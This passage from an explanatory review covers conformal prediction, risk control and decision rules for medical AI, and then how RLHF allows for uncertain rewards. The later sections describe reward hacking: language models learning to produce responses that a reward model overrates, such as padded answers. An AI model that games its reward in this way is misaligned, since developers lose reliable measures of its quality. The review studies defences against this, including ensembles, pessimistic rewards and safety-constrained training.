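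Other methods try to remove less information from answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples answers that already meet a calibrated confidence threshold instead of deleting claims afterwards. It reports that this gives more useful answers than filtering, especially when claims depend on each other. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) adjusts how specific each claim is. A model unsure of "5 mg twice a day" could fall back on "a low dose", which is more likely to be true but may be too vague to prescribe from.

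### Limits on other kinds of error

A prediction set either contains the truth or misses it, but many errors are a matter of degree. Overlooking one of a patient's ten drug interactions is less serious than overlooking all ten. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that limits the average of a loss the user defines. The loss must have a known maximum B and must never rise as the system becomes more cautious. The most cautious setting must also meet the limit.

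The user picks the least cautious setting for which

(n × average loss on past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose the loss is the share of a patient's interactions that the model fails to list, so the maximum loss, B, is 1. With 99 past patients and a limit of 10%, the average past loss can be at most 9/99, or 9.1%.

If the hospital knew the new patient's loss at every setting, it could find the least cautious setting that kept the average loss over all 100 patients within 10%. Because the patients are exchangeable, the new patient's expected loss at that setting equals this average. The formula instead assigns the new patient the maximum loss, so it always picks a setting at least as cautious. More caution never raises the loss, so the new patient's expected loss stays within 10%.

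Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, defining the loss as the share of a polyp's area that the model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average loss on new images was 9.87%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a way to improve any valid rule of this kind under the same basic assumptions.

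The loss can also reflect severity, unlike the fixed error penalty in abstention training. For example, a misspelt name could have a loss of 0.01 and a fatal dose a loss of 1. But strict limits still need as much data as before. With B = 1, guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.1% requires at least 999 past cases, and with exactly 999, all of them must have had a loss of zero.

Risk control can also limit the errors of a model that abstains. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a right answer or an abstention has a loss of 0. If the limit is 2% and the hospital has 999 past questions, the model may get at most 19 of them wrong, since (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02. The hospital picks the lowest confidence threshold that meets this condition.

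However, this guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. If the limit is 2% and the model answers only 10% of questions, as many as 20% of the answers that doctors receive could be wrong. A hospital that wants no more than 2% of those answers to be wrong needs a different guarantee.

That guarantee is harder to get because the error rate among given answers can rise with the threshold. Suppose a threshold of 80% lets through 100 answers with 10 errors, and a threshold of 90% lets through 50 with 6 errors. The stricter threshold raises the error rate from 10% to 12%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, their basic rule can let the loss exceed the limit by almost any amount. They also give a more conservative rule that remains valid, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic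 Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such losses.

A simpler option is to fix the threshold in advance and test it on fresh cases. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in 149 independent answers would be 0.98^149, or about 4.9%. A hospital that sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. If it tries several thresholds on the same cases and keeps the best one, it needs to correct for the multiple tests.

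The share of false claims in a filtered answer raises the same difficulty, because a stricter filter may delete more true claims than false ones. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, aims to limit this share on average and counts it as zero when the filter removes every claim. A system that returned nothing half the time could then meet a 10% limit even if 20% of the claims in its other answers were false.

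### What an average hides

A 90% guarantee can coexist with terrible results for some patients. Suppose the list contains the true diagnosis for 94% of patients in a group that makes up 95% of the total, and for only 14% of the remaining patients. Overall coverage is

0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90.

The hospital gets the overall coverage it asked for, even though the method fails for six in seven patients in the smaller group. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal prediction as giving "personalized" uncertainty. No method can give a useful guarantee for each patient without further assumptions about the data, because a patient with an unusual combination of features may have no close match among past cases.

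The average coverage also may not hold for the cases that look easiest. Suppose 40 of 100 patients get a list of every possible diagnosis and 60 get a single diagnosis. The full lists always include the correct one, so 90% coverage overall requires only 50 of the 60 single diagnoses to be right, or 83%. A hospital that treats every single diagnosis as settled could be wrong about 17% of those patients, rather than 10%.

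One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared this with a single cut-off and with their own adaptive method, which predicts from the question's content how strict the filter should be. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 12B with a target of 80%. Each cell shows the share of filtered answers with no false claims, then the share of claims removed.

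| Topic | One cut-off for all | Separate cut-off for each topic | Adaptive cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% / 81% | 80% / 88% | 81% / 89% |
| Events | 74% / 79% | 79% / 82% | 78% / 81% |
| Biographies | 75% / 80% | 80% / 81% | 80% / 83% |
| Landmarks | 80% / 81% | 81% / 81% | 79% / 79% |
| Books | 86% / 84% | 81% / 80% | 81% / 80% |
| Cities | 86% / 87% | 81% / 84% | 81% / 84% |
| Inventions | 86% / 88% | 79% / 82% | 80% / 83% |
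| Movies | 88% / 85% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 81% |

With one cut-off, answers about artworks fell 15 points short of the target. Separate cut-offs fixed this by deleting more claims about artworks and fewer about movies or inventions, so the total amount of content removed hardly changed.

Separate cut-offs take more data because each group needs enough past cases of its own, at least 99 for 99% coverage. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a hospital would need about 1,980 past patients to find 99 from that group. The hospital must also know which group a new patient belongs to, and it gets no guarantee for groups it hasn't defined.

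The adaptive method doesn't need group labels, and in experiments it came close to the target on every topic. But its guarantee holds only on average over all questions, so the results could be worse for kinds of questions that are rare in the data.

### When new cases differ from old ones

None of these cut-offs is guaranteed to hold after a distribution shift. Chen and colleagues tested this by calibrating a filter for Qwen3-4B on labeled claims from GPT-4. The share of answers with no false claims fell below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was largest on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods avoided the drop but deleted many more true claims, and they didn't avoid it consistently with other models.

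The researchers also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Results fell far short of the target as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. A hospital would have to know in advance roughly how often such errors occur.

If a hospital knows how its patients have changed, it can give more weight to the past cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose 20% of past patients were elderly and 60% of new ones are. Each elderly past patient then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each younger one gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The method computes the cut-off from the weighted scores.

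This form of weighting assumes that only the mix of patients has changed. If the illness has changed, so that the same symptoms now point to a different diagnosis, the weights don't help. The hospital also has to estimate the weights accurately, and it can't give weight to a kind of patient missing from its records. Uneven weights also make the data less informative. By a standard formula, 1,000 past patients with the weights above provide about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones.

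Online updating doesn't require the hospital to know what has changed. In a simple version with a 10% target, the system raises the cut-off by 0.009 after each miss, which makes later lists longer, and lowers it by 0.001 after each success. One miss and nine successes cancel out, so the cut-off stays level only when the miss rate is 10%. For scores with a fixed range, the long-run miss rate approaches 10% no matter how the cases change.

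These adjustments require the hospital to learn each patient's true diagnosis, and some patients never get a confirmed one. If a biopsy result takes three weeks, the system can keep missing diagnoses for three weeks before it adjusts. The long-run guarantee is also weak on its own, since a system could meet it by listing every possible diagnosis for nine out of every ten patients and none for the tenth.

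## Which decision rule should turn an uncertain prediction into an action?

To decide how to treat a patient, a hospital needs more than a calibrated probability or a 90% prediction set. It must also judge how good or bad each treatment would be under each diagnosis, and it needs a rule for combining those judgments with the prediction. Reasonable rules can lead to different treatments for the same patient.

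### One patient under four rules

Suppose a patient's chest pain comes from either a heart attack or acid reflux, and a model puts the chance of a heart attack at 5%. The doctor can send him home, keep him for observation or treat him for a heart attack now. The table gives each outcome an invented utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes.

| Action | If heart attack | If reflux |
|---|---|---|
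| Send home | 0 | 100 |
| Observe | 60 | 80 |
| Treat now | 90 | 62 |

Expected utility weights each result by its probability:

- Send home: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Observe: 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 80 = 79
- Treat now: 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 62 = 63.4

Sending the patient home is best until the chance of a heart attack reaches 25%. Observation is best from 25% to 37.5%, and treatment is best above that. These two cutoffs extend the single confidence threshold for answering or abstaining to a choice among several actions.

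The rule relies on the 5% being right. Simeone shows that if a model is calibrated, acting as if its probabilities were true gives the highest average utility of any policy based on those probabilities alone. Hullman and colleagues point out that this may not hold for a doctor who has information the model lacks, such as that the patient has turned gray and sweaty.

The max-min rule ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst possible result is best. The worst results are 0 for sending the patient home, 60 for observation and 62 for treatment, so the doctor treats him. This rule suits someone who knows which diagnoses are possible but has no idea how likely each one is.

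Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, but it measures how far each result falls short of the best one available for that diagnosis. This shortfall is the regret. If the patient has a heart attack, treatment would have scored 90, so sending him home has a regret of 90 and observation 30. If he has reflux, sending him home would have scored 100, so observation has a regret of 20 and treatment 38. The doctor observes him because observation has the smallest maximum regret, at 30, compared with 38 for treatment and 90 for sending him home. The rule assumes that regret is what matters.

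Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, uses a range of probabilities. Suppose the hospital's records are consistent with any chance of a heart attack from 2% to 30%. The rule calculates each action's expected utility at the probability in that range that is worst for that action. At 30%, sending the patient home gives 70 and observation gives 74. Treatment is worst at 2%, where it gives about 62.6. The rule chooses observation because 74 is the highest of these values.

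This last rule becomes expected utility if the range shrinks to a single probability, and max-min if the range runs from 0% to 100%. It also becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates. If more records narrowed the range to between 3% and 8%, sending the patient home would score 92 and observation 78.4.

### Setting a floor with value at risk

Value at risk suits a user who wants to limit the risk of a bad outcome. An action's value at risk is the highest utility that it reaches with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the risk level the user accepts. At α = 10%, sending the patient home scores 100, because 95% of such patients have reflux, while observation scores 80 and treatment 62. At α = 1%, the 5% chance of a heart attack exceeds the accepted risk, so the scores become 0, 60 and 62, and treatment scores highest.

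A doctor using value at risk at α = 10% would send the patient home even if a missed heart attack had a utility of minus a million, because the measure ignores how bad the disregarded cases are. Conditional value at risk, a standard measure in finance, corrects this by averaging the results over the worst cases. If the doctor sends the patient home, half of the worst 10% of cases are heart attacks and half are reflux, so their average is 50. The average is 70 for observation and 62 for treatment.

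| Rule | Send home | Observe | Treat now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at 5% | 95 | 79 | 63.4 | Send home |
| Max-min over both diagnoses | 0 | 60 | 62 | Treat now |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 90 | 30 | 38 | Observe |
| Maxmin expected utility, 2% to 30% | 70 | 74 | 62.6 | Observe |
| Value at risk, α = 10% | 100 | 80 | 62 | Send home |
| Value at risk, α = 1% | 0 | 60 | 62 | Treat now |
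| Average of the worst 10% | 50 | 70 | 62 | Observe |

A hospital that trusts its probabilities should start with expected utility. If it trusts only a range of probabilities, maxmin expected utility makes better use of that range than max-min, which ignores probabilities.

### From a prediction set to an action

A hospital can also set a lower bound on the outcome without trusting the model's probabilities. It builds a conformal prediction set, which here is a list of possible diagnoses, and uses the max-min rule to choose the action whose worst outcome across that list is best. If the true diagnosis is on the list, the actual outcome can't be worse than that worst case. A 90% set includes the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, so the bound holds at least that often.

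In the example, a 90% set can contain only reflux, which has a probability of 95%, and a doctor following max-min then sends the patient home. A 99% set has to include both diagnoses, so the doctor treats him for a heart attack. The evidence and utilities are the same in both cases, so the choice of risk level alone decides the treatment. Among 1,000 patients like this one, a doctor using the 90% set would send home 50 people with heart attacks, while one using the 99% set would treat 950 people for heart attacks they weren't having. A hospital shouldn't choose either level just because it is conventional.

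Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that if a user knows only a set's coverage, and α is below 50%, no other rule offers a better guarantee than max-min. The user can't rule out that the true diagnosis is always the one on the list for which the chosen action works worst, so they can count on no more than each action's worst result on the list. Max-min picks the action whose worst result is best.

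They also proved that max-min over the right prediction set achieves the highest possible value at risk. This set contains every diagnosis under which the action with the highest value at risk yields at least that value. By definition, the set includes the true diagnosis often enough, and max-min over it guarantees the same floor. An ordinary conformal set may differ, because its construction usually doesn't consider utilities.

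Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), which builds the sets with the utilities in view. It works roughly as follows.

1. For each patient, use the model's probabilities to calculate how much the floor would rise if the hospital accepted more risk. For the patient with a 5% chance of a heart attack, accepting that 5% risk raises the floor from 62 (treat now) to 100 (send home). For a second patient with a 30% chance, the same gain of 38 points requires a 30% risk.
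2. Set one price for risk and accept risk only where the gain exceeds the cost. At 5 points per percentage point, the first patient's risk costs 25 points, so he goes home. The second patient's would cost 150, so the doctor treats her.
3. Use past cases with known diagnoses to find the lowest price at which the sets reach the target coverage.
4. Apply max-min to the new patient's set and report the worst utility on it as the floor.

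If the two kinds of patient are equally common, the average risk is 2.5% and the average floor is 81. The floor holds in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases, provided new cases resemble the past ones. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, though poor probabilities lead to lower floors.

This guarantee is an average over patients, so it can fail badly for the most ill. In the example, every patient of the first kind who has a heart attack goes home, yet the hospital meets its 2.5% limit. Kiyani and colleagues say their approach extends to separate guarantees for chosen groups of patients, but they leave guarantees for each true diagnosis to future work.

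### What Risk-Averse Calibration achieved on chest X-rays

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC with an image classifier, not a language model, on chest X-rays from four groups of patients. They set these utilities with AI assistance:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
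| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

A baseline policy that calibrated the classifier's probabilities and then maximized expected utility took no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With α = 2%, RAC took no action for fewer than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. RAC also had higher average utility than max-min applied to three other kinds of conformal set.

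The utilities explain much of this result. Under this table, max-min selects more testing whenever the set contains any two or more conditions. More testing never scores below 4, so caution sacrifices little utility. In the paper's second experiment, on film recommendations, the system had no middle option and could only recommend a film or not. RAC made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users disliked, but average utility fell by 15%.

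The table also makes expected utility look reckless. It scores a needless test 6 points below no action for a healthy patient, but a missed COVID-19 case only 8 points below testing. If a patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, expected utility therefore favors doing nothing until the chance of COVID-19 reaches 43%, a threshold few doctors would accept. With a heavier penalty for missed cases, expected utility would also have led to more tests, and RAC's advantage might have been smaller.

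### Having a language model set up the decision

All of these rules need someone to supply the possible outcomes and their utilities, and most need probabilities as well. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, had a language model supply all three and left only the final choice to a fixed rule. Their method has four steps:

1. The model lists unknown factors that affect the user's goal, such as next year's weather, with a few possible values for each.
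2. It rates each value on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Software converts the ratings to probabilities, treating the factors as independent.
3. Software draws scenarios from those probabilities and pairs them with the available actions. The model ranks the pairs by how well they serve the user's goal, and a Bradley-Terry model, the formula that RLHF uses for preferences, turns the rankings into utilities.
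4. Software averages the utilities for each action and picks the highest.

A user can inspect every step of DeLLMa and see, for instance, that a recommendation depends on a doubtful forecast. Liu, Fu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on choosing which fruit to plant and which stock to buy, and scored it by how often it picked the option that turned out best. The best DeLLMa versions, running on GPT-4, got 73.3% right on fruit and 64.2% on stocks. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model given the question directly, got 33.3% and 35.0% at a similar cost.

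These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The 120 fruit problems are all the possible selections of two or more from the same seven fruits, and they all use results from a single year. That year's best fruit is the right answer in 63 of them, so a method that picked it whenever it was an option would score at least 52.5%. The stock problems likewise use seven stocks and a single month. Hullman and colleagues also warn against judging decisions by how they turned out, because a sensible choice can have an unlucky result.

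The probabilities seem to have contributed little. A smaller configuration of DeLLMa on GPT-4 scored 60.0% on fruit, and 58.3% when the researchers made every value of each factor equally likely. The drop was larger with Claude 3, from 40.8% to 32.5%. Most of the benefit probably came from having the model compare specific scenarios.

Later results are mixed. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that it scored 72.2% on the fruit problems with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.0% for a version of DeLLMa on GPT-4. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, the rival method scored 55.0%, below the 58.3% the model scored when asked directly. *PlanU* (2025), which also proposes a competing method, reports that DeLLMa did poorly on a choice between a certain profit of 0.9 and a 60% chance of 1, even though the second option is worth only 0.6 on average.

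No one seems to have published a rerun of DeLLMa on the leading models of 2026, so its large lead over direct questioning may not have lasted. Liu, Fu and colleagues didn't test DeLLMa on medical decisions.

### Can newer models apply the rule themselves?

The strongest recent models come closer to switching actions at the right probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested models on three tasks, one of which was deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. They presented the same decision to each model as a probability threshold, as a statement of how bad each of two kinds of error would be, and as a bet. Of the three models whose thresholds they show, GPT-5.6 Terra switched actions closest to the right probability, and its threshold hardly changed with the wording. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting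 when the decision was presented as a bet.

Experiments on medical decisions gave similar results. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found only small discrepancies between the strongest models' stated probabilities and their decisions in simplified diagnosis tasks. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), capable models changed their emergency triage recommendations when told how heavily to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary escalation.

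These results differ from those of the tests in which models barely abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose. One possible reason is that the models in those tests had to judge their own answers, while the models here judged a patient's condition. A hospital shouldn't assume that a model that is good at one kind of decision will be good at the other.

Small models, which a hospital might run on its own computers to protect patient data, do much worse. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters simple choices between acting and holding back. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Step-by-step reasoning cut this to 5–8% for three of the models.

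The stakes also distorted the small models' probabilities. Adding costs and benefits to the same evidence moved the stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. Fine-tuning on worked examples of decisions reduced both problems, but the models still made more errors when the payoffs took an unfamiliar form.

A simple precaution is to ask the model for the probability first, in a separate prompt that doesn't mention the stakes, and have ordinary software apply the decision rule. The action will then follow from that probability, and the hospital can change the utilities without running the model again. The hospital still has to check that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

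### Objections to cautious rules

Under max-min, a hospital treats the chest-pain patient whether his chance of a heart attack is 5% or one in a million, as long as a heart attack stays on the list of possible diagnoses. Prediction sets help by leaving out diagnoses that the model finds implausible, but Hullman and colleagues note that the sets don't show which of the remaining diagnoses are more credible. A hospital with reasonably reliable probabilities loses useful information if it acts on the set alone. Hullman and colleagues also suggest that people may care more about the quality of their decisions than about coverage, so designers could set a minimum utility and then maximize coverage.

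Caution can also forgo large benefits. For 1,000 patients like the one in the example, treating everyone yields a total utility of 63,400, compared with 95,000 for sending everyone home. If a utility of 0 understates how bad it is to miss a heart attack, as a defender of max-min might argue, correcting it also makes expected utility more cautious. With a utility below −320 for sending home a patient who is having a heart attack, observation would have the highest expected utility even at a 5% chance of a heart attack. A hospital that sets very low utilities for deaths and then applies max-min may be counting the same danger twice. Doubt about the probabilities is a better reason to use a cautious rule.

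Another objection is that nobody has agreed on the utilities. DeLLMa derives its utilities from a language model's rankings. With GPT-4, these matched human preferences 70.4% of the time. Those preferences came from the paper's own authors, who agreed with each other 77.5% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that utilities can be hard to define, and leave the effect of getting them wrong to future work.

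But a hospital that refuses to write down utilities still uses them implicitly. If it admits patients only when the chance of a heart attack is at least 2%, it treats a missed heart attack as 49 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Writing the figure down at least lets doctors and patients dispute it. They may not need to agree on an exact number. In the example, maximizing expected utility means sending the patient home whether a missed heart attack has a utility of 0 or −300. Max-min is more sensitive here, since lowering the utility of needless treatment from 62 to 59 changes the chosen action from treatment to observation.

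A model may not detect that the cost of an error is missing. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues sometimes withheld the cost of one or both kinds of error and put irrelevant details in its place. Without reasoning first, the small models identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised that accuracy to at least 93% for five of the six models. For most of them, the best arrangement was to have one fine-tuned model check whether any costs were missing and another make the decision.

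Cautious rules can also depend heavily on which outcomes someone chose to list. Chest pain occasionally comes from a tear in the aorta, for which some heart-attack treatments are dangerous. Suppose that, for a patient with a tear, being sent home has a utility of 0, observation 50 and immediate treatment 10. Adding the tear to the list changes max-min's choice from treatment to observation, however rare tears are. If the tear is given a probability of 0.1%, subtracted from the probability of reflux, no action's expected utility changes by more than about 0.1.

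Minimax regret depends on which actions are available too. Suppose the hospital could also operate immediately, with a utility of 100 if the patient is having a heart attack and 0 if it is reflux. The largest regret for observation rises from 30 to 40, while treatment's stays at 38, so the doctor now treats the patient instead of observing. Adding surgery changes the decision even though surgery, with a largest regret of 100, is not itself chosen.

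Every rule fails if the true diagnosis is missing from the list, and a language model that writes the list may leave it out. Adding "something else" to the list lets expected utility allow for surprises, but it can leave max-min unable to choose between actions. If "something else" could be fatal whatever the doctor does, every action has the same worst result. Safety checkers that plan for the worst among several theories of harm face a similar problem. Before using max-min, a hospital therefore has to decide which remote possibilities to leave out, which requires judging roughly how likely they are.

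## How can training allow for doubt about what people want?

Most decision rules need a measure of how good each outcome is. RLHF gets this measure from a reward model, whose scores do not indicate how reliable they are. A language model can therefore learn to produce responses that score well only because the reward model misjudges them. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing several reward models, or by testing the trained model against a safety limit before release. A more radical proposal is to build assistants that treat the user's goal as unknown and ask about it.

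### Why hard optimization finds a reward model's errors

Suppose a reward model judges ordinary responses well but greatly overrates an odd kind that the language model produces once in 500 attempts. If a developer samples 10 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping an overrated response is 2%. With 512 samples, it is 64%. Sampling more responses helps at first, because there are better ones to choose from, but after a while it mainly finds responses that the reward model overrates.

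Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring responses more common, whatever the reason for their scores. The result, called reward over-optimization, is that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human raters so that they could measure "true" quality. As optimization moved the language model away from its starting point, true quality rose and then fell.

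RLHF's KL penalty slows this decline, but it discourages improvements as well as exploits. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback also slows it, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that each round helps less than the one before. More capable models may not solve the problem either. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites research in which more capable systems often had higher scores but lower true quality than less capable ones, though size made little difference in an experiment with two sizes of language model.

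One wrong score can also distort what a model learns from good responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a brief, practical tip. The language model writes four responses. The reward model gives 8 to a concise, useful one and 20 to a long, repetitive one, and the average of all four is 9. A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The useful response ends up with −0.15 and the repetitive one with +1.66, so training makes the useful response less likely.

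### Using several reward models

An ensemble of reward models exposes some of the doubt about what people want. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. The models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman, a disagreement that a developer with only one model would not have seen.

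Suppose that three reward models give response A scores of 9, 9 and 1, and response B scores of 6, 6 and 5.5. The best response depends on how the developer combines the scores:

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.33 | 5.83 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 5.5 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.71 | 5.54 | B |

The last two rules are pessimistic, because they lower a response's score when the reward models disagree about it. Taking the minimum score applies max-min reasoning to reward models instead of diagnoses. Pessimism avoids a bad response if the third model's low score for response A reflects a real fault, but gives up a good one if that score is wrong.

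Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the benefit of allowing for noise in rewards with a toy problem that has three possible responses. Training on noisy rewards left the model worse than its starting point 39% of the time, and allowing for the noise cut this to 0.15%. But the method used the exact noise level of each reward, which a real developer would have to estimate.

Running several reward models also takes more computation. Pan and colleagues instead train one reward model to give a range for each score, and use conformal prediction to set how wide each range is. Training then gives less weight to responses with wide ranges, such as the padded tip. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that this reduces reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's errors), but they report tests only of how well the method predicts ratings.

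### One formula behind the pessimistic rules

Developers first used such rules as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and a mean-minus-penalty rule from a single formula. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards. They then imagine an adversary who can shift this distribution toward low rewards but must pay β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The adversary's best move leaves

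effective reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r stands for each possible reward.

The formula approaches the mean when β is high, because shifting the distribution is then heavily penalized, and approaches the minimum as β falls toward zero. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Because the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the amount subtracted grows faster with disagreement than the penalty in the table.

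The formula gives response A a value of 6.26 at β = 100, 5.57 at β = 10 and 2.10 at β = 1. Response B stays between 5.80 and 5.83 throughout. The choice therefore switches from A to B when β falls below about 15.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the bell-curve version in practice, because an ensemble usually has too few reward models to show the distribution's full shape. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. The bell-curve version can also set rewards far too low. At β = 1, it gives response A a reward of −4.33, although no reward model scored that response below 1.

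The paper has no experiments, and its theory doesn't prove that pessimism is right. A Bayesian calculation in the paper gives the formula with its signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the reward. Pessimism is a precaution against exploitation, and a developer has to decide how much to apply.

### Pessimism when choosing among sampled answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism on best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. They estimated doubt with a small network rather than an ensemble. The network learned to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. Its error is larger on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from each answer's reward.

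The network was trained only on answers to GSM8K's arithmetic problems, but it was also tested on two harder sets of problems. Llama-3.2-3B wrote up to 512 answers to each question. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with all 512.

| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
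|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

With 512 sampled answers on GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. With the best number of answers for each method, the gain was only 3.3 points, so much of the benefit comes from limiting the harm of sampling too many. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The results come from one small language model and mainly one reward model.

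The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not how wrong it is. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates. The answer had neat numbered steps but gave half of 400 pounds of laundry as 50 pounds. The penalty moved it close to the bottom because it lacked the required answer format, according to Yu and colleagues. A familiar mistake in the right format might well avoid a large penalty, while a correct diagnosis of a rare disease could lose points for being unusual.

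### Errors that all the reward models share

An ensemble of reward models can't correct an error that all its members make. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members had similar patterns of error. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

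Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. If J reward models are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent reward models would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reward models are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are still worth fewer than two.

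Disagreement doesn't reveal shared errors either. Response B's scores of 6, 6 and 5.5 look trustworthy, but all three could be 3 points too high because the raters liked its confident tone. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can tell from the scores alone whether they are inflated or the response really is 3 points better. A developer needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or a record of what happened to the patient. A stronger model used as a referee isn't enough by itself, because the developer can't tell its errors from errors the whole ensemble shares.

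An ensemble trained on pooled ratings may not show disagreement between people either, because every member can correctly predict the majority's choice even if the doctors among the raters preferred the other response.

### Can conservative training backfire?

A developer can also be cautious by keeping the language model close to its starting point. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that this makes later reward hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on existing preference pairs, limiting drift at three different strengths. They then trained each version further against three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the limit became stronger.

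This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the paper's claim of statistical significance (p < 0.05) can't be right. The damage measure is the amount by which reward exceeds accuracy, each relative to its starting value, or zero if reward is lower. For most of training, reward was lower, which is the opposite of what reward hacking would produce.

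The study's design and explanation also have problems. The versions with a stronger limit in the first stage also had a stronger one in the second, so the study can't isolate the effect of the first. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a model's output less varied and so easier to push toward the reward model's errors. Yet before the second stage, they measured almost the same entropy in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82). The study is a reason to check a conservatively trained model again after further training, but not to avoid conservative training.

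### Testing a safety limit before release

Pessimistic rewards lower the risk of a bad result without limiting it to a stated level. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, propose a method that does set a limit, called high-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). It is a Seldonian algorithm, which means that the user defines unsafe behavior and a small probability δ, and the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. HC-RLHF has four steps:

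1. People compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The developer fits a reward model to the first set of judgments and a cost model, which scores harm, to the second. Both use the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. The developer sets aside some prompts for a final test.
3. Training on the other prompts maximizes reward while keeping average cost, plus a safety margin, below a limit. The margin is deliberately large, because a model that only just meets the limit in training would often fail the final test.
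4. The trained model answers the prompts set aside, and the cost model scores its responses. If a statistical upper bound on the average cost is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

For δ = 10% and a large test, the upper bound is about

average cost + 1.28 × standard deviation / √(number of prompts).

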